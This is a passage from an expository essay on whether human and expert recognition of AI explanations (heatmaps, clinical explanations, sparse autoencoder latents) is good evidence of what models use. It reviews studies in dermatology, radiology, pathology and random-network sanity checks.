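| First explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each explanation matched the model's decisions on at least 97% of cases. This is possible because different inputs can carry the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove it with a simple case in which two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal:

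model: answer yes if x₂ ≥ 0

explanation: answer yes if x₁ ≥ 0

The two rules always give the same output, but the explanation leaves out the only input the model uses. If x₂ is race and x₁ is a harmless variable that tracks it perfectly, the explanation will reassure readers even though the model relies on race.

With about ten students per row, the difference between 70% and 88% means little, but the gap between either figure and 10% is large. I think it would be too harsh to blame bias for all of this. The students could not check what an explanation left out, although the instructions warned them that it showed only correlations. When six others could query the model interactively, for instance about how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it.

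González and colleagues tested more directly whether people project their own beliefs onto a model. Participants read a passage and a question and predicted which words a language model would pick as its answer. One model was deliberately bad. It had learned to pick the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. Participants saw the model's real answer after each attempt, and the analysis left out everyone's first 15 attempts.

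| What participants saw | Predicted the bad model's answer | Gave the correct answer instead |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 16% | 48% |
| Words highlighted by integrated gradients | 58% | 22% |
| Words highlighted by plain gradients | 69% | 6% |

Without help, people kept giving the answer they would have chosen themselves, even after 15 corrections. Highlighting the words that most affected the model's output largely stopped this. So an explanation can correct people's expectations as well as confirm them, at least when the model's rule is simple and people get feedback.

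The same study shows how prior beliefs can distort comparisons between explanation methods. Participants saw explanations from two models and picked the better model. When they compared a good model with a bad one, they were right 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients. When the second model was mediocre and its behavior less obviously strange, they were right 52% and 85% of the time. Half of the comments on integrated gradients in this harder comparison complained of irrelevant words. González and colleagues point out that those words may still have been the more faithful account of the model. If so, participants did badly with the better explanations because the words in them seemed irrelevant.

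### Does expertise protect?

Most of these participants were online workers. Specialists know more about the material, which should help them notice when an explanation is wrong. But they also have stronger expectations, which could make a familiar explanation more persuasive.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 623 lay people decided whether a mole was melanoma or harmless. When the AI system was right, written explanations from a language model raised their accuracy by 13.4 points. When it was wrong, the explanations lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points, while a prediction alone lowered it by 14.6. In one case the system had mistaken a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. Xu and colleagues suggest that naming a feature such as an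 irregular border can make people reinterpret an ambiguous picture to fit.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the likely diagnosis for a range of skin conditions. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. But their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could not have fallen far. Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI system more often than the physicians did. This comparison is better evidence that experience helps, because the task was the same. Physicians still deferred, however, and more of them did so when they saw the AI system's suggestion before making their own diagnosis. That increase was largest, at 19 points, with the written explanations.

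Radiologists did less well in Gallée, Lisson and colleagues' *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024). Six of them, four with more than nine years' experience, used a model's help to judge whether 36 lung nodules were malignant. The model was wrong on half of them. For some nodules, the radiologists saw only its prediction. For others, they also saw scores for properties that radiologists themselves use, such as how round or spiky the nodule is, and for some of these they saw example images of each property as well. When they had both scores and examples, their accuracy rose where the model was right and fell where it was wrong. Their confidence in its wrong predictions also tended to rise as they were shown more explanation.

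Of the clinical studies, this one is closest to the dermatologist's situation, because its explanations used the experts' own vocabulary. It is also very small, with 36 judgments of wrong predictions for each type of display. The radiologists had to work from flat images instead of the three-dimensional scans they were used to, which Gallée and colleagues think may have made them less confident and easier to sway.

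The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a much larger trial, which tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a biased model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of the cases correctly.

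| AI assistance | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and image-based explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so they may have helped a little or not at all. Jabbour says that for explanations to help, "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating", which medical training doesn't teach. A smaller experiment in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* had a similar result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also had heatmaps, but the gain from adding heatmaps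 was not statistically significant.

Expertise gives some protection against a wrong answer, but less when the expert sees the answer first or when it is put in familiar terms. All of these clinicians were judging patients, and nobody asked them to say what a feature detects. An expert can know enough medicine to reject a wrong diagnosis and still be mistaken about why the model made it, so the trials are only indirect evidence about the dermatologist's label.

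The most direct evidence comes from the BERT experiment, in which blinded annotators could answer that there was no pattern. They found patterns 5.7 times as often in neurons' sentences as in random sentences, a much higher ratio than any in the bird study, so people who look without prompting do not see themes everywhere. But random directions yielded patterns about as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern was good evidence that the sentences had something in common and almost no evidence that a neuron was special.

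### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to withhold the classifier's purpose, the diagnosis and any suggested label until the expert has described what she sees. Kim, Meister and colleagues hid the class names for this reason. When they revealed the true names in a test with everyday objects, people became slightly worse at choosing the right prediction, possibly because they began to favor heatmaps that neatly covered the named object. But context also helps experts see well. A radiologist who doesn't know the patient's history may miss a real sign, and Gallée's radiologists may have become more suggestible because they lacked it.

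Blinding protects only the comparison it covers. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, had doctors criticize explanations of an insulin-dosing model and added their medical knowledge as constraints until the doctors agreed that the explanations made medical sense. Three endocrinologists then compared the original and final explanations without knowing which were which, and the final ones agreed better with expert opinion. The comparison was fair, but the constraints changed only how the explanations were generated, while the dosing model stayed the same. If the model had been using something medically absurd, this process could have hidden it.

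Decoys, which are sets of images that don't come from a real feature, measure how readily an expert finds a theme. Suppose she sees 30 sets from real features and 30 decoys in random order, and names a theme in 24 of the first and 18 of the second. Her 80% success rate is much less impressive given that she also named a theme in 60% of the decoys. The decoys take up half of her time, which is a serious drawback if she is a pathologist. They also have to be hard to spot. Random photographs are too easy, and a harder test uses groups of similar photographs, or the top images from random directions or an untrained network.

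Decoys work only if the expert can answer "no theme." The three researchers who judged Gemma's latents had that option, and they caught most of the incoherent ones. But a cautious expert may also reject a real pattern that her field hasn't described, so it is better to offer a separate answer, "there is a pattern, but I can't name it."

González and colleagues recommend including bad models, so that people can't succeed by assuming the model thinks as they do. They also recommend removing time pressure, because people rely more on prior beliefs when rushed. Another suggestion is to use fictitious subjects, such as medicines for aliens. This effectively removes prior beliefs, but also expertise, so it suits tests of an explanation method better than tests of a dermatologist.

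An expert can also write her label down before seeing the images that will test it. She then can't stretch "pigment network" to cover a ruler's tick marks. If she wants to revise the label afterwards, she needs fresh images to test the new one. Cinà and colleagues turn this into a procedure that they call semantic match. The user looks at one explanation, writes down what she thinks it shows, and then compares two groups of cases:

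A = cases whose explanations are similar to the first one

B = cases that fit the written hypothesis

If the clinician has read the liver heatmap correctly, the scans that produce similar heatmaps and the scans that show a fatty liver should be largely the same. Suppose that of 1,000 scans, 100 produce similar heatmaps, 160 show a fatty liver, and 40 do both. Precision is 40/100, or 0.40, and recall is 40/160, or 0.25. She was right that the first patient had a fatty liver, but 60 of the 100 similar heatmaps come from patients who don't.

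Cinà and colleagues first tried this on simulated data in which one input reversed the effect of another. The model predicted perfectly, so it must have learned the reversal. Their hypothesis that the explanations captured this reversal scored 0.92 out of 1 at separating the cases that fit it from the rest. They then trained a model to judge whether a red shape was big or small compared with the other shapes in a picture. It was right 91.5% of the time, and some of the heatmaps suggested that it was using the red shape, as it should. But across the test images, the red shape received little of the heatmaps' total weight. The correct answer depends only on the red shape and the largest and smallest shapes, yet together these tended to receive less than half of the weight.

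Cinà and colleagues conclude that the model was probably using a spurious cue. It may have been, but small errors spread over a large background could also add up to a large share of the heatmap's weight. Because the hypotheses in this experiment were about the heatmaps' own numbers, a good match was largely built in. Measuring every heatmap, instead of looking at a few, overturned the first impression. The procedure also needs someone to decide which explanations count as similar, and its results changed with the wording of the hypothesis. Most importantly, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes that the explanations are reasonably faithful to the model. If the heatmap is wrong about what the model uses, a perfect match shows only that the clinician has read the heatmap correctly.

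## What does it show when several experts agree?

The dermatologist may have said "pigment network" because she expected to find one. One check is to show the same photographs to a colleague who hasn't heard her answer. If he gives the same name, the label is no longer just one person's impression. His agreement is stronger evidence if the two would rarely agree by chance and don't tend to make the same mistakes.

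Suppose they each look at 100 image patches, say whether each one contains a pigment network, and agree on 90. Researchers usually correct such a figure for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreements, and pₑ is the share to expect if both had scattered their yeses and noes at random while keeping the same totals. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The same 90% can give very different values:

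| Both say yes | Both say no | Only she says yes | Only he says yes | pₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In the first row, each dermatologist says yes to 90 patches. By chance, they would both say yes to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the patches and both say no to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Their actual agreement is 8 points higher, out of a possible 18. In the second row, each says yes to half the patches, so they would agree on 50% by chance. Their actual agreement is 40 points higher, out of a possible 50.

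When researchers show experts mostly strong examples of a feature, nearly every answer is yes. If two dermatologists said yes to all of 100 patches, they would agree perfectly, but kappa would be undefined (0/0), and they would not have shown that they can tell a patch with a pigment network from one without.

Kappa should also be compared with a baseline, because specialists often disagree about ordinary medical findings. In *Interobserver variation in the classification of tumor deposits in rectal cancer* (Brouwer, Lord and colleagues, 2021), eight gastrointestinal pathologists with a median of 18 years' experience classified 50 nodules of cancer lying apart from the main tumor. They agreed 73.5% of the time on whether a nodule had started as a lymph node, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.38. When they had to choose among four origins, all eight agreed on only three nodules. So a kappa of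 0.4 for a learned feature would be unimpressive, but no worse than for some distinctions pathologists already have to make.

The same study has a real example of low kappa despite high agreement. The pathologists agreed 95.5% of the time on whether a nodule had a subcapsular sinus, a narrow space under the outer shell of a lymph node, but kappa was only 0.20. They reported the sinus in 14 of 400 judgments, so they would nearly always have agreed by chance. The confidence interval for kappa ran from −0.30 to 0.70, which is too wide to conclude much about how well they recognize the sinus.

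### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Agreement measures reliability, which is whether different people give the same answer. Validity is whether the answer is right. The staging rules for these nodules show that experts can agree without evidence that their answer is right. According to Brouwer and colleagues, an early rule counted every nodule larger than 3 millimeters as a "tumor deposit", and pathologists who applied it reached a kappa of 0.84. They could agree because size is easy to measure. A later rule went by the nodule's outline, and kappa fell to 0.21. Brouwer and colleagues write that neither size nor shape had any scientific basis as a criterion.

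Vague labels are easy to agree on for a similar reason. Two dermatologists who see pictures of moles and bare skin will agree almost perfectly, with a kappa close to 1, on which ones show a "pigmented lesion", even though the label is almost useless.

Experts can also share a mistake. Two people who judge independently will seldom choose the same wrong name, so their agreement is decent evidence that the name is right. But dermatologists learn from the same atlases and look for the same signs. If the feature responds to the brown color that usually accompanies the mesh, and not to the mesh itself, both dermatologists will still name the mesh, and a third from the same training program probably will too. The same problem arises when interpretability researchers agree about a language model's latents, or when a classifier's heatmaps match dermatologists' criteria.

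It therefore helps to compare the experts' judgments with the feature as well as with each other, and to check separately how the feature relates to the model's output. Few studies do all of this. The one that comes closest is about colorectal cancer.

### Tumor cells beside fat

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) developed a model on microscope slides from 3,652 cases of stage II and III colorectal cancer (*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*). It learned to predict how long patients would survive the disease without being given a list of features to look for. Given one patient who died of the cancer within five years and one who didn't, it ranked the first as higher-risk about 70% of the time. Nine facts doctors already record, such as the tumor's grade and its spread to lymph nodes, explained only 18% of the variation in the model's scores.

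To find out what else the scores reflected, the team used a second network to sort 100,000 patches of tumor into 200 clusters of similar-looking images. This network had learned visual similarity from ordinary photographs, so the clusters did not come from the survival model. Even so, the proportions of a patient's tumor that fell into each cluster explained 73% of the variation in the survival model's scores in one validation set and 80% in another.

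The survival model gave the patches in one cluster an average score of 2.76, while the next-highest cluster averaged 0.97. Patches in which pathologists had marked cancer cells inside blood or lymph vessels, a well-known danger sign, averaged 1.03. Two pathologists, given no other information, described 15 typical patches from each of the ten most informative clusters. The highest-scoring cluster showed small clumps of abnormal tumor cells among fat, and the team named it the tumor-adipose feature.

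Two pathologists and three colleagues from other fields, all co-authors of the study, then tested whether they could recognize it. They looked at 50 examples, practiced on 50 more patches with feedback, and then judged 200 new patches, half of them from the cluster. The clustering program's label counted as the right answer. The pathologists were right on 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches, and the others on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%.

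This is a much better test than asking for a name, because the readers had to predict new cases, the positives were a random sample of the cluster instead of its most typical members, and half of the correct answers were no. But the test had no near-misses. The negatives were random patches from tumor regions, so someone who said yes to any patch with plenty of fat might also have done well. That could be why the pathologists' training gave them no advantage.

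The pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of the patches, which is more than either agreed with the program. One differed from the program on 26 patches and the other on 19, and they differed from each other on 13. With only two possible answers, the number of patches on which both differed from the program must be

(26 + 19 − 13) / 2 = 16

If the pathologists had departed from the cluster independently, there would have been two or three such patches. They evidently shared an idea of the feature that did not quite match the cluster. Their idea was wrong about the cluster 16 times, but it may have described the tissue better than the cluster did, because the program sometimes included patches of inflamed tissue or nerve cells in the fat that only looked like cancer.

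In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues then tested the feature at a different hospital. Two pathologists in Monza, Italy, studied the published patches and looked for the feature in 258 patients' slides under an ordinary microscope. They graded it as absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread, and chose the same grade for 72% of patients. They agreed on whether the feature was widespread 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69. For comparison, L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for agreement on whether standard slides show cancer cells in vessels, a finding pathologists routinely report.

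Patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it, after adjustment for stage (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). Patients who had it in only one or several places did no worse than those without it. The planned main analysis, which counted "several places" as positive, gave a smaller ratio of 1.55. In that analysis, the result for deaths from the cancer itself was not statistically significant, but there were only 36 such deaths.

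### Pathologists had already noticed it

Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes the Monza study as the first, to the company's knowledge, to demonstrate that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The experts did learn the feature, but it was not entirely new. Around the time of the original study, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, described a very similar feature they had noticed in their everyday work.

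Martin, Grosser and colleagues (2021), in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*, defined their marker strictly. At the tumor's advancing edge, a tumor gland or a group of at least five tumor cells must touch fat cells, with no reactive tissue in between. One such spot makes the tumor positive. Two pathologists independently classified 449 tumors in two groups and reached kappas of 0.87 and 0.77. The lower kappa again corresponds to 90% raw agreement. In a timed sample, they averaged 21 seconds per tumor. Martin and colleagues credit these results to the simple definition, which doesn't require judging how much of the pattern is present.

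Members of both teams later compared the two patterns. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, checked the patches published with the original study against the SARIFA definition:

| Patches | Number that met the SARIFA definition |
|---|---|
| 25 closest to the center of the cluster | 25 |
| 25 drawn at random from the cluster | 16 |
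| 100 test patches from the cluster | 63 |
| 125 patches from outside the cluster | 0 |

In the wider sample, about a third of the patches did not fit the pathologists' description. Often a strip of connective tissue or inflammation separated the tumor from the fat, or only mucus touched the fat. Anyone who saw only the most typical patches would have concluded that the program and the pathologists had found exactly the same thing.

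The difference may matter to patients. Among 138 tumors without direct contact, 45 still had the tumor-adipose feature, and these 45 patients did not have significantly worse survival than the rest. The comparison may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and their overall survival did tend to be worse. Still, the result raises the possibility that direct contact accounts for most of the danger and that the program's cluster is a slightly less precise measure of that contact. Pathologists can reliably apply both labels, "tumor cells near fat" and "tumor cells touching fat", so agreement alone can't settle which is better.

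There is now fairly strong evidence that the pathologists' version is linked to survival. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pooled seven groups of patients, totalling 5,932 people. Those with direct contact died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of those without it (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01), after adjustment for other risk factors. For deaths from any cause, the ratio was 1.53. Every study was retrospective, there were too few studies to check whether disappointing results had gone unpublished, and two of the four authors had helped to establish the marker. Still, the results varied little between groups.

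### What the survival model responds to

These studies show that people can learn to recognize the tumor-adipose feature, and that it is associated with worse survival and with high scores from the survival model. Other models' scores have a similar association. In *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026), which covers more than 4,000 patients, tumors in direct contact with fat were more common in the high-risk group. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* (2024) describes another prognostic model whose heatmaps unexpectedly highlighted fat cells close to tumor cells.

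None of these studies tested whether the survival model's output depends on tumor cells lying beside fat. The model's design does settle part of the question. It turns each patch i into a list of numbers fᵢ, averages the lists over the patient's n patches, and applies a set of weights w:

score = w · (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ = (1/n) Σᵢ (w · fᵢ)

The patient's score is an average of patch scores, so patches from the tumor-adipose cluster raise it. But each patch is scored as a whole, and it contains much more than the boundary between tumor and fat. The model might be responding to how abnormal the tumor cells look, the lack of scar-like tissue around them, or a staining detail that differs near fat.

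Tumors usually reach fat by growing deep into or through the bowel wall, so Wulczyn and colleagues considered whether the feature might just indicate depth, which doctors already use to stage the cancer. But among tumors in the same depth category, both the feature and the model's score still predicted survival, which makes it less likely that the feature is only a stand-in for depth. The result doesn't show what in the patches raises the score. To find out, someone could digitally replace the fat with connective tissue, leave the tumor cells as they are, and run the model again.

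In a related project, *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, Krogue, Azizi and colleagues (2023) used slides from the same Austrian archive to predict whether a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The archive had scanned most of the cases without spread first, and an early version of the model learned to use this difference. Even among patients whose cancer had not spread, it gave higher probabilities of spread to slides scanned after a certain date. The team examined the slides, the scanner's metadata and the notes on the scanning but never found out what had changed, and they dropped the earlier slides from model development. Pathologists could not have identified this cue by agreeing about the visible tissue, because nobody could see it.

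### Recognition as a source of hypotheses

An expert's recognition can still lead to a discovery about a disease when nobody knows whether the model uses what the expert recognized. In *Automated acquisition of explainable knowledge from unannotated histopathology images*, Yamamoto, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2019) used networks to compress images of prostate tissue that had no diagnoses marked on them into 100 features. One pathologist, the study's second author, then interpreted the images closest to the center of each feature.

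He recognized many of the features. Some resembled the growth patterns behind the Gleason score, the standard grading system for prostate cancer. Others showed cancer-free connective tissue, which pathologists don't usually evaluate. This tissue tended to be dense in features associated with the cancer's return and loose in features that weren't. A predictor based on the 100 features ranked patients by their risk of recurrence within a year somewhat better than the Gleason score did. Its area under the curve was 0.820, compared with 0.744 for the Gleason score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The confidence intervals overlapped, but the predictor also did better than the Gleason score at two other hospitals, and combining the features with the Gleason score gave the best results.

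Unlike the colorectal survival model, this predictor took the features as its input, so its output had to depend on at least some of them. The features' names are less certain. There was only one reader, so agreement can't be measured, and a second pathologist might have described the connective tissue differently or found nothing remarkable in it. Yamamoto and colleagues report that the networks "appeared to have mastered the basic concept of the Gleason score". A simpler interpretation is that the networks grouped images that look alike, and cancers of the same grade look alike. "Dense connective tissue away from the tumor" is still a promising lead, since other researchers can measure it on new slides and test whether it predicts recurrence.

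Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, built their study around this kind of follow-up. They trained a network to tell male from female eyes in photographs of the retina, which ophthalmologists cannot do. From visualizations of the network, they drew up 14 measurable guesses about how the eyes differ. They tested these on 100 photographs not used in training, and nine held. They then tested those nine on 400 more photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests, and five held again. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of one quadrant of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was also darker.

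The second round was essential because, at the usual 5% threshold, 14 worthless guesses would produce at least one false positive about half the time. Four of the nine guesses that passed the first round failed the second, even though it used four times as many photographs. The five guesses that passed both rounds probably amount to fewer than five separate discoveries, because longer vessels will tend to have more branches and cover more of the retina.

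Delavari and colleagues also taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists, whose guesses had been no better than chance. They improved substantially after a brief training session. The team says it treats the visualizations as inspiration for hypotheses, not as a precise account of how the network decides. Its measurements support a claim about male and female eyes, but to learn whether the network relies on vessel length, the team would have had to change the vessels in the photographs and see whether the network changed its answer.

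## Would experts recognize features in a network that had learned nothing?

The dermatologist's recognition of pigment network is evidence that the melanoma classifier uses it only if she would have been less likely to recognize a feature that the classifier doesn't use. Bayes' rule applies here as it did to people's approval of predictions:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(recognized | used) / P(recognized | not used)

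Suppose there is a 0.30 chance, before she looks, that the classifier uses the feature in front of her, and that experts recognize features in use at a rate of 0.90. The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The rest depends on how often experts recognize features that the classifier doesn't use:

| Rate at which experts recognize unused features | Ratio | Chance that the classifier uses the feature, once she recognizes it |
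|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 4.5 | 0.66 |

All these rates are illustrative. Most studies that show features to experts report a rate like the 0.90 but don't measure the rate for unused features, so readers can't tell which row applies to the study.

One way to estimate that rate is to run the same procedure on a null model, such as a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a similar check in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing thousands of spots at once.

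Features in a random network are an imperfect substitute for the unused features of a trained one. The melanoma classifier may have learned to detect body hair in its early layers without using it to classify images, and any dermatologist would recognize hair. Experts could therefore recognize unused features in a trained network at a higher rate than features in a random one.

### Heatmaps of a scrambled network

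Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a classifier trained on everyday photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. After each step, they recomputed the heatmaps for the same photographs. A heatmap that reflects what the classifier learned should change as the learned weights are replaced.

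Heatmaps from plain gradients and from GradCAM changed when the network's weights were randomized. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which traces the output back to the pixels and discards negative signals along the way, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Heatmaps from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, also stayed almost the same.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several blocks of random weights, a person could still make out the bird in the heatmap, and the strength of the highlighting still followed the original. But the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction, lost their correlation with the original almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues explain this by noting that several popular methods roughly multiply each pixel by a gradient:

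mapᵢ = xᵢ × gᵢ

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i and gᵢ is how sensitive the output is to that pixel. If the g's are random, the map is the original picture multiplied by noise, and it is still zero wherever the picture is black. So a white digit on a black background will show up in the map whatever the network computes.

Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, have a further bias toward outlines. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network with one random filter. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the neighboring filter positions are active. In an even patch of color, these positions all behave alike, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge the pattern of active positions changes, and the gradient changes too. The resulting heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that involves no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues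 warn that people who take such outlines for an explanation risk confirmation bias. On a photograph of a mole, an edge detector would pick out the border and the lines of the mesh, and a dermatologist would recognize both.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that this test's outcome depends on the images. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. So the method responds to what a model has learned, at least in some tasks. But most photographs of moles contain a single object, and in such images a map that follows the model can look much the same as one that follows the edges.

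### Labels for an untrained language model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared trained Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, with several randomized versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomized everything else. They also used the models' actual weights from before training.

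They trained an autoencoder on each version and sampled 100 latents from each. A language model labeled these latents and scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked words. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. An average score that looks like evidence of learned concepts could therefore have come from an untrained model.

Heap and colleagues also included a control in which a token got a new random vector each time it appeared. Scores for the control were close to chance. The scoring method could therefore detect when the activations had no consistent connection to the text, but not whether the model had learned anything.

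The result doesn't hold for every model. In the smallest Pythia models, the randomized versions scored noticeably worse than trained ones. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work that found differences. Trenton Bricken and colleagues could separate trained from random one-layer models by their label scores, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

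The examples suggest that the averages hide latents that simply fire on a particular word or word-piece. One latent in a fully randomized model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model labelled it as nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". A linguist would have given it the more sensible and correct label "the word-piece Stark". Latents in other untrained versions fired on "papers" and "small".

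Heap and colleagues measured how narrow each latent was by the entropy of its activation across tokens:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token t in its top examples. A latent that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of zero, and the entropy rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers. In randomized models, it was generally lower and did not show this increase, and latents that fired on more varied tokens tended to have worse labels. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

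The strength of the evidence depends on what the expert recognizes. A random network could easily have produced examples that share a single word, but it is much less likely to have produced twenty sarcastic sentences that have no words in common.

### Structure that exists before training

Random networks can have recognizable features because text and images are already structured before a network processes them. For example, a random network gives every occurrence of "Stark" the same meaningless starting vector, so an autoencoder can pick out those occurrences.

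Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose each input x is a sum of a few features from a large set. Let z hold the amount of each feature and let the columns of D hold their directions. Now multiply the input by a random weight matrix W:

x = Dz

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the features and their amounts are the same, so an autoencoder trained on Wx can still look for them. This calculation leaves out the nonlinear steps in real networks. In experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found signs that these steps preserve the sparse structure and may strengthen it, but they did not establish which effect explains the Pythia results.

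Photographs of moles with a pigment network share colors, line widths and spacing, which affect how strongly even a random filter responds. The nine photographs with the strongest response could therefore all show a pigment network. The dermatologist's label would then describe the photographs correctly, even though the classifier had learned nothing about skin.

Inherited structure also affects probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a test with the trained language model BERT and 100 copies with random weights. The experimenters trained a probe on each layer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and calculated

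p = (1 + number of random copies that did at least as well) / (100 + 1)

Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information. Probes on the random copies can do well because random layers preserve the identity of the words, and a probe can learn that certain words are usually nouns or usually appear in bad reviews. A probe can therefore do better than guessing by using information that was already in the model's input.

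Learning made a clearer difference in a test of geography. A probe on the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of named places. Passing those embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the probe did much better on the trained model than on the random versions.

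### Random parts in a trained model's dictionary

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues reversed Heap's experiment by keeping the language model fully trained and making parts of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each latent fires, and its decoder holds the directions used to rebuild the activations. The researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with three baselines.

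In the frozen-decoder baseline, the decoder directions were random and never changed, while the encoder learned freely. In the soft-frozen baseline, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) In the frozen-encoder baseline, each latent responded to a random pattern in the activations, and training adjusted only its threshold and the decoder.

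On Google's Gemma-2-2B, the best baseline nearly matched the fully trained autoencoder on three common tests. The first measured interpretability with a detection test that used 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts per latent, and the baseline scored 0.87 against the trained autoencoder's 0.90. The second, probing, measured how well a single latent predicts a concept such as sentiment or profession, and the baseline scored 0.69 against 0.72. The third was causal editing, in which a successful edit might change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave French as its answer for the language Parisians speak. The baseline scored 0.73 on this test against 0.72.

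These figures take the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did well on everything:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would therefore score about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than no edit. Across two models and several types of autoencoder, full training gave significantly better results in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The baselines don't quite match trained autoencoders, but partly random dictionaries come close enough that a high score is poor evidence of learned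 directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and combined about 20 of them to make each data point. The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

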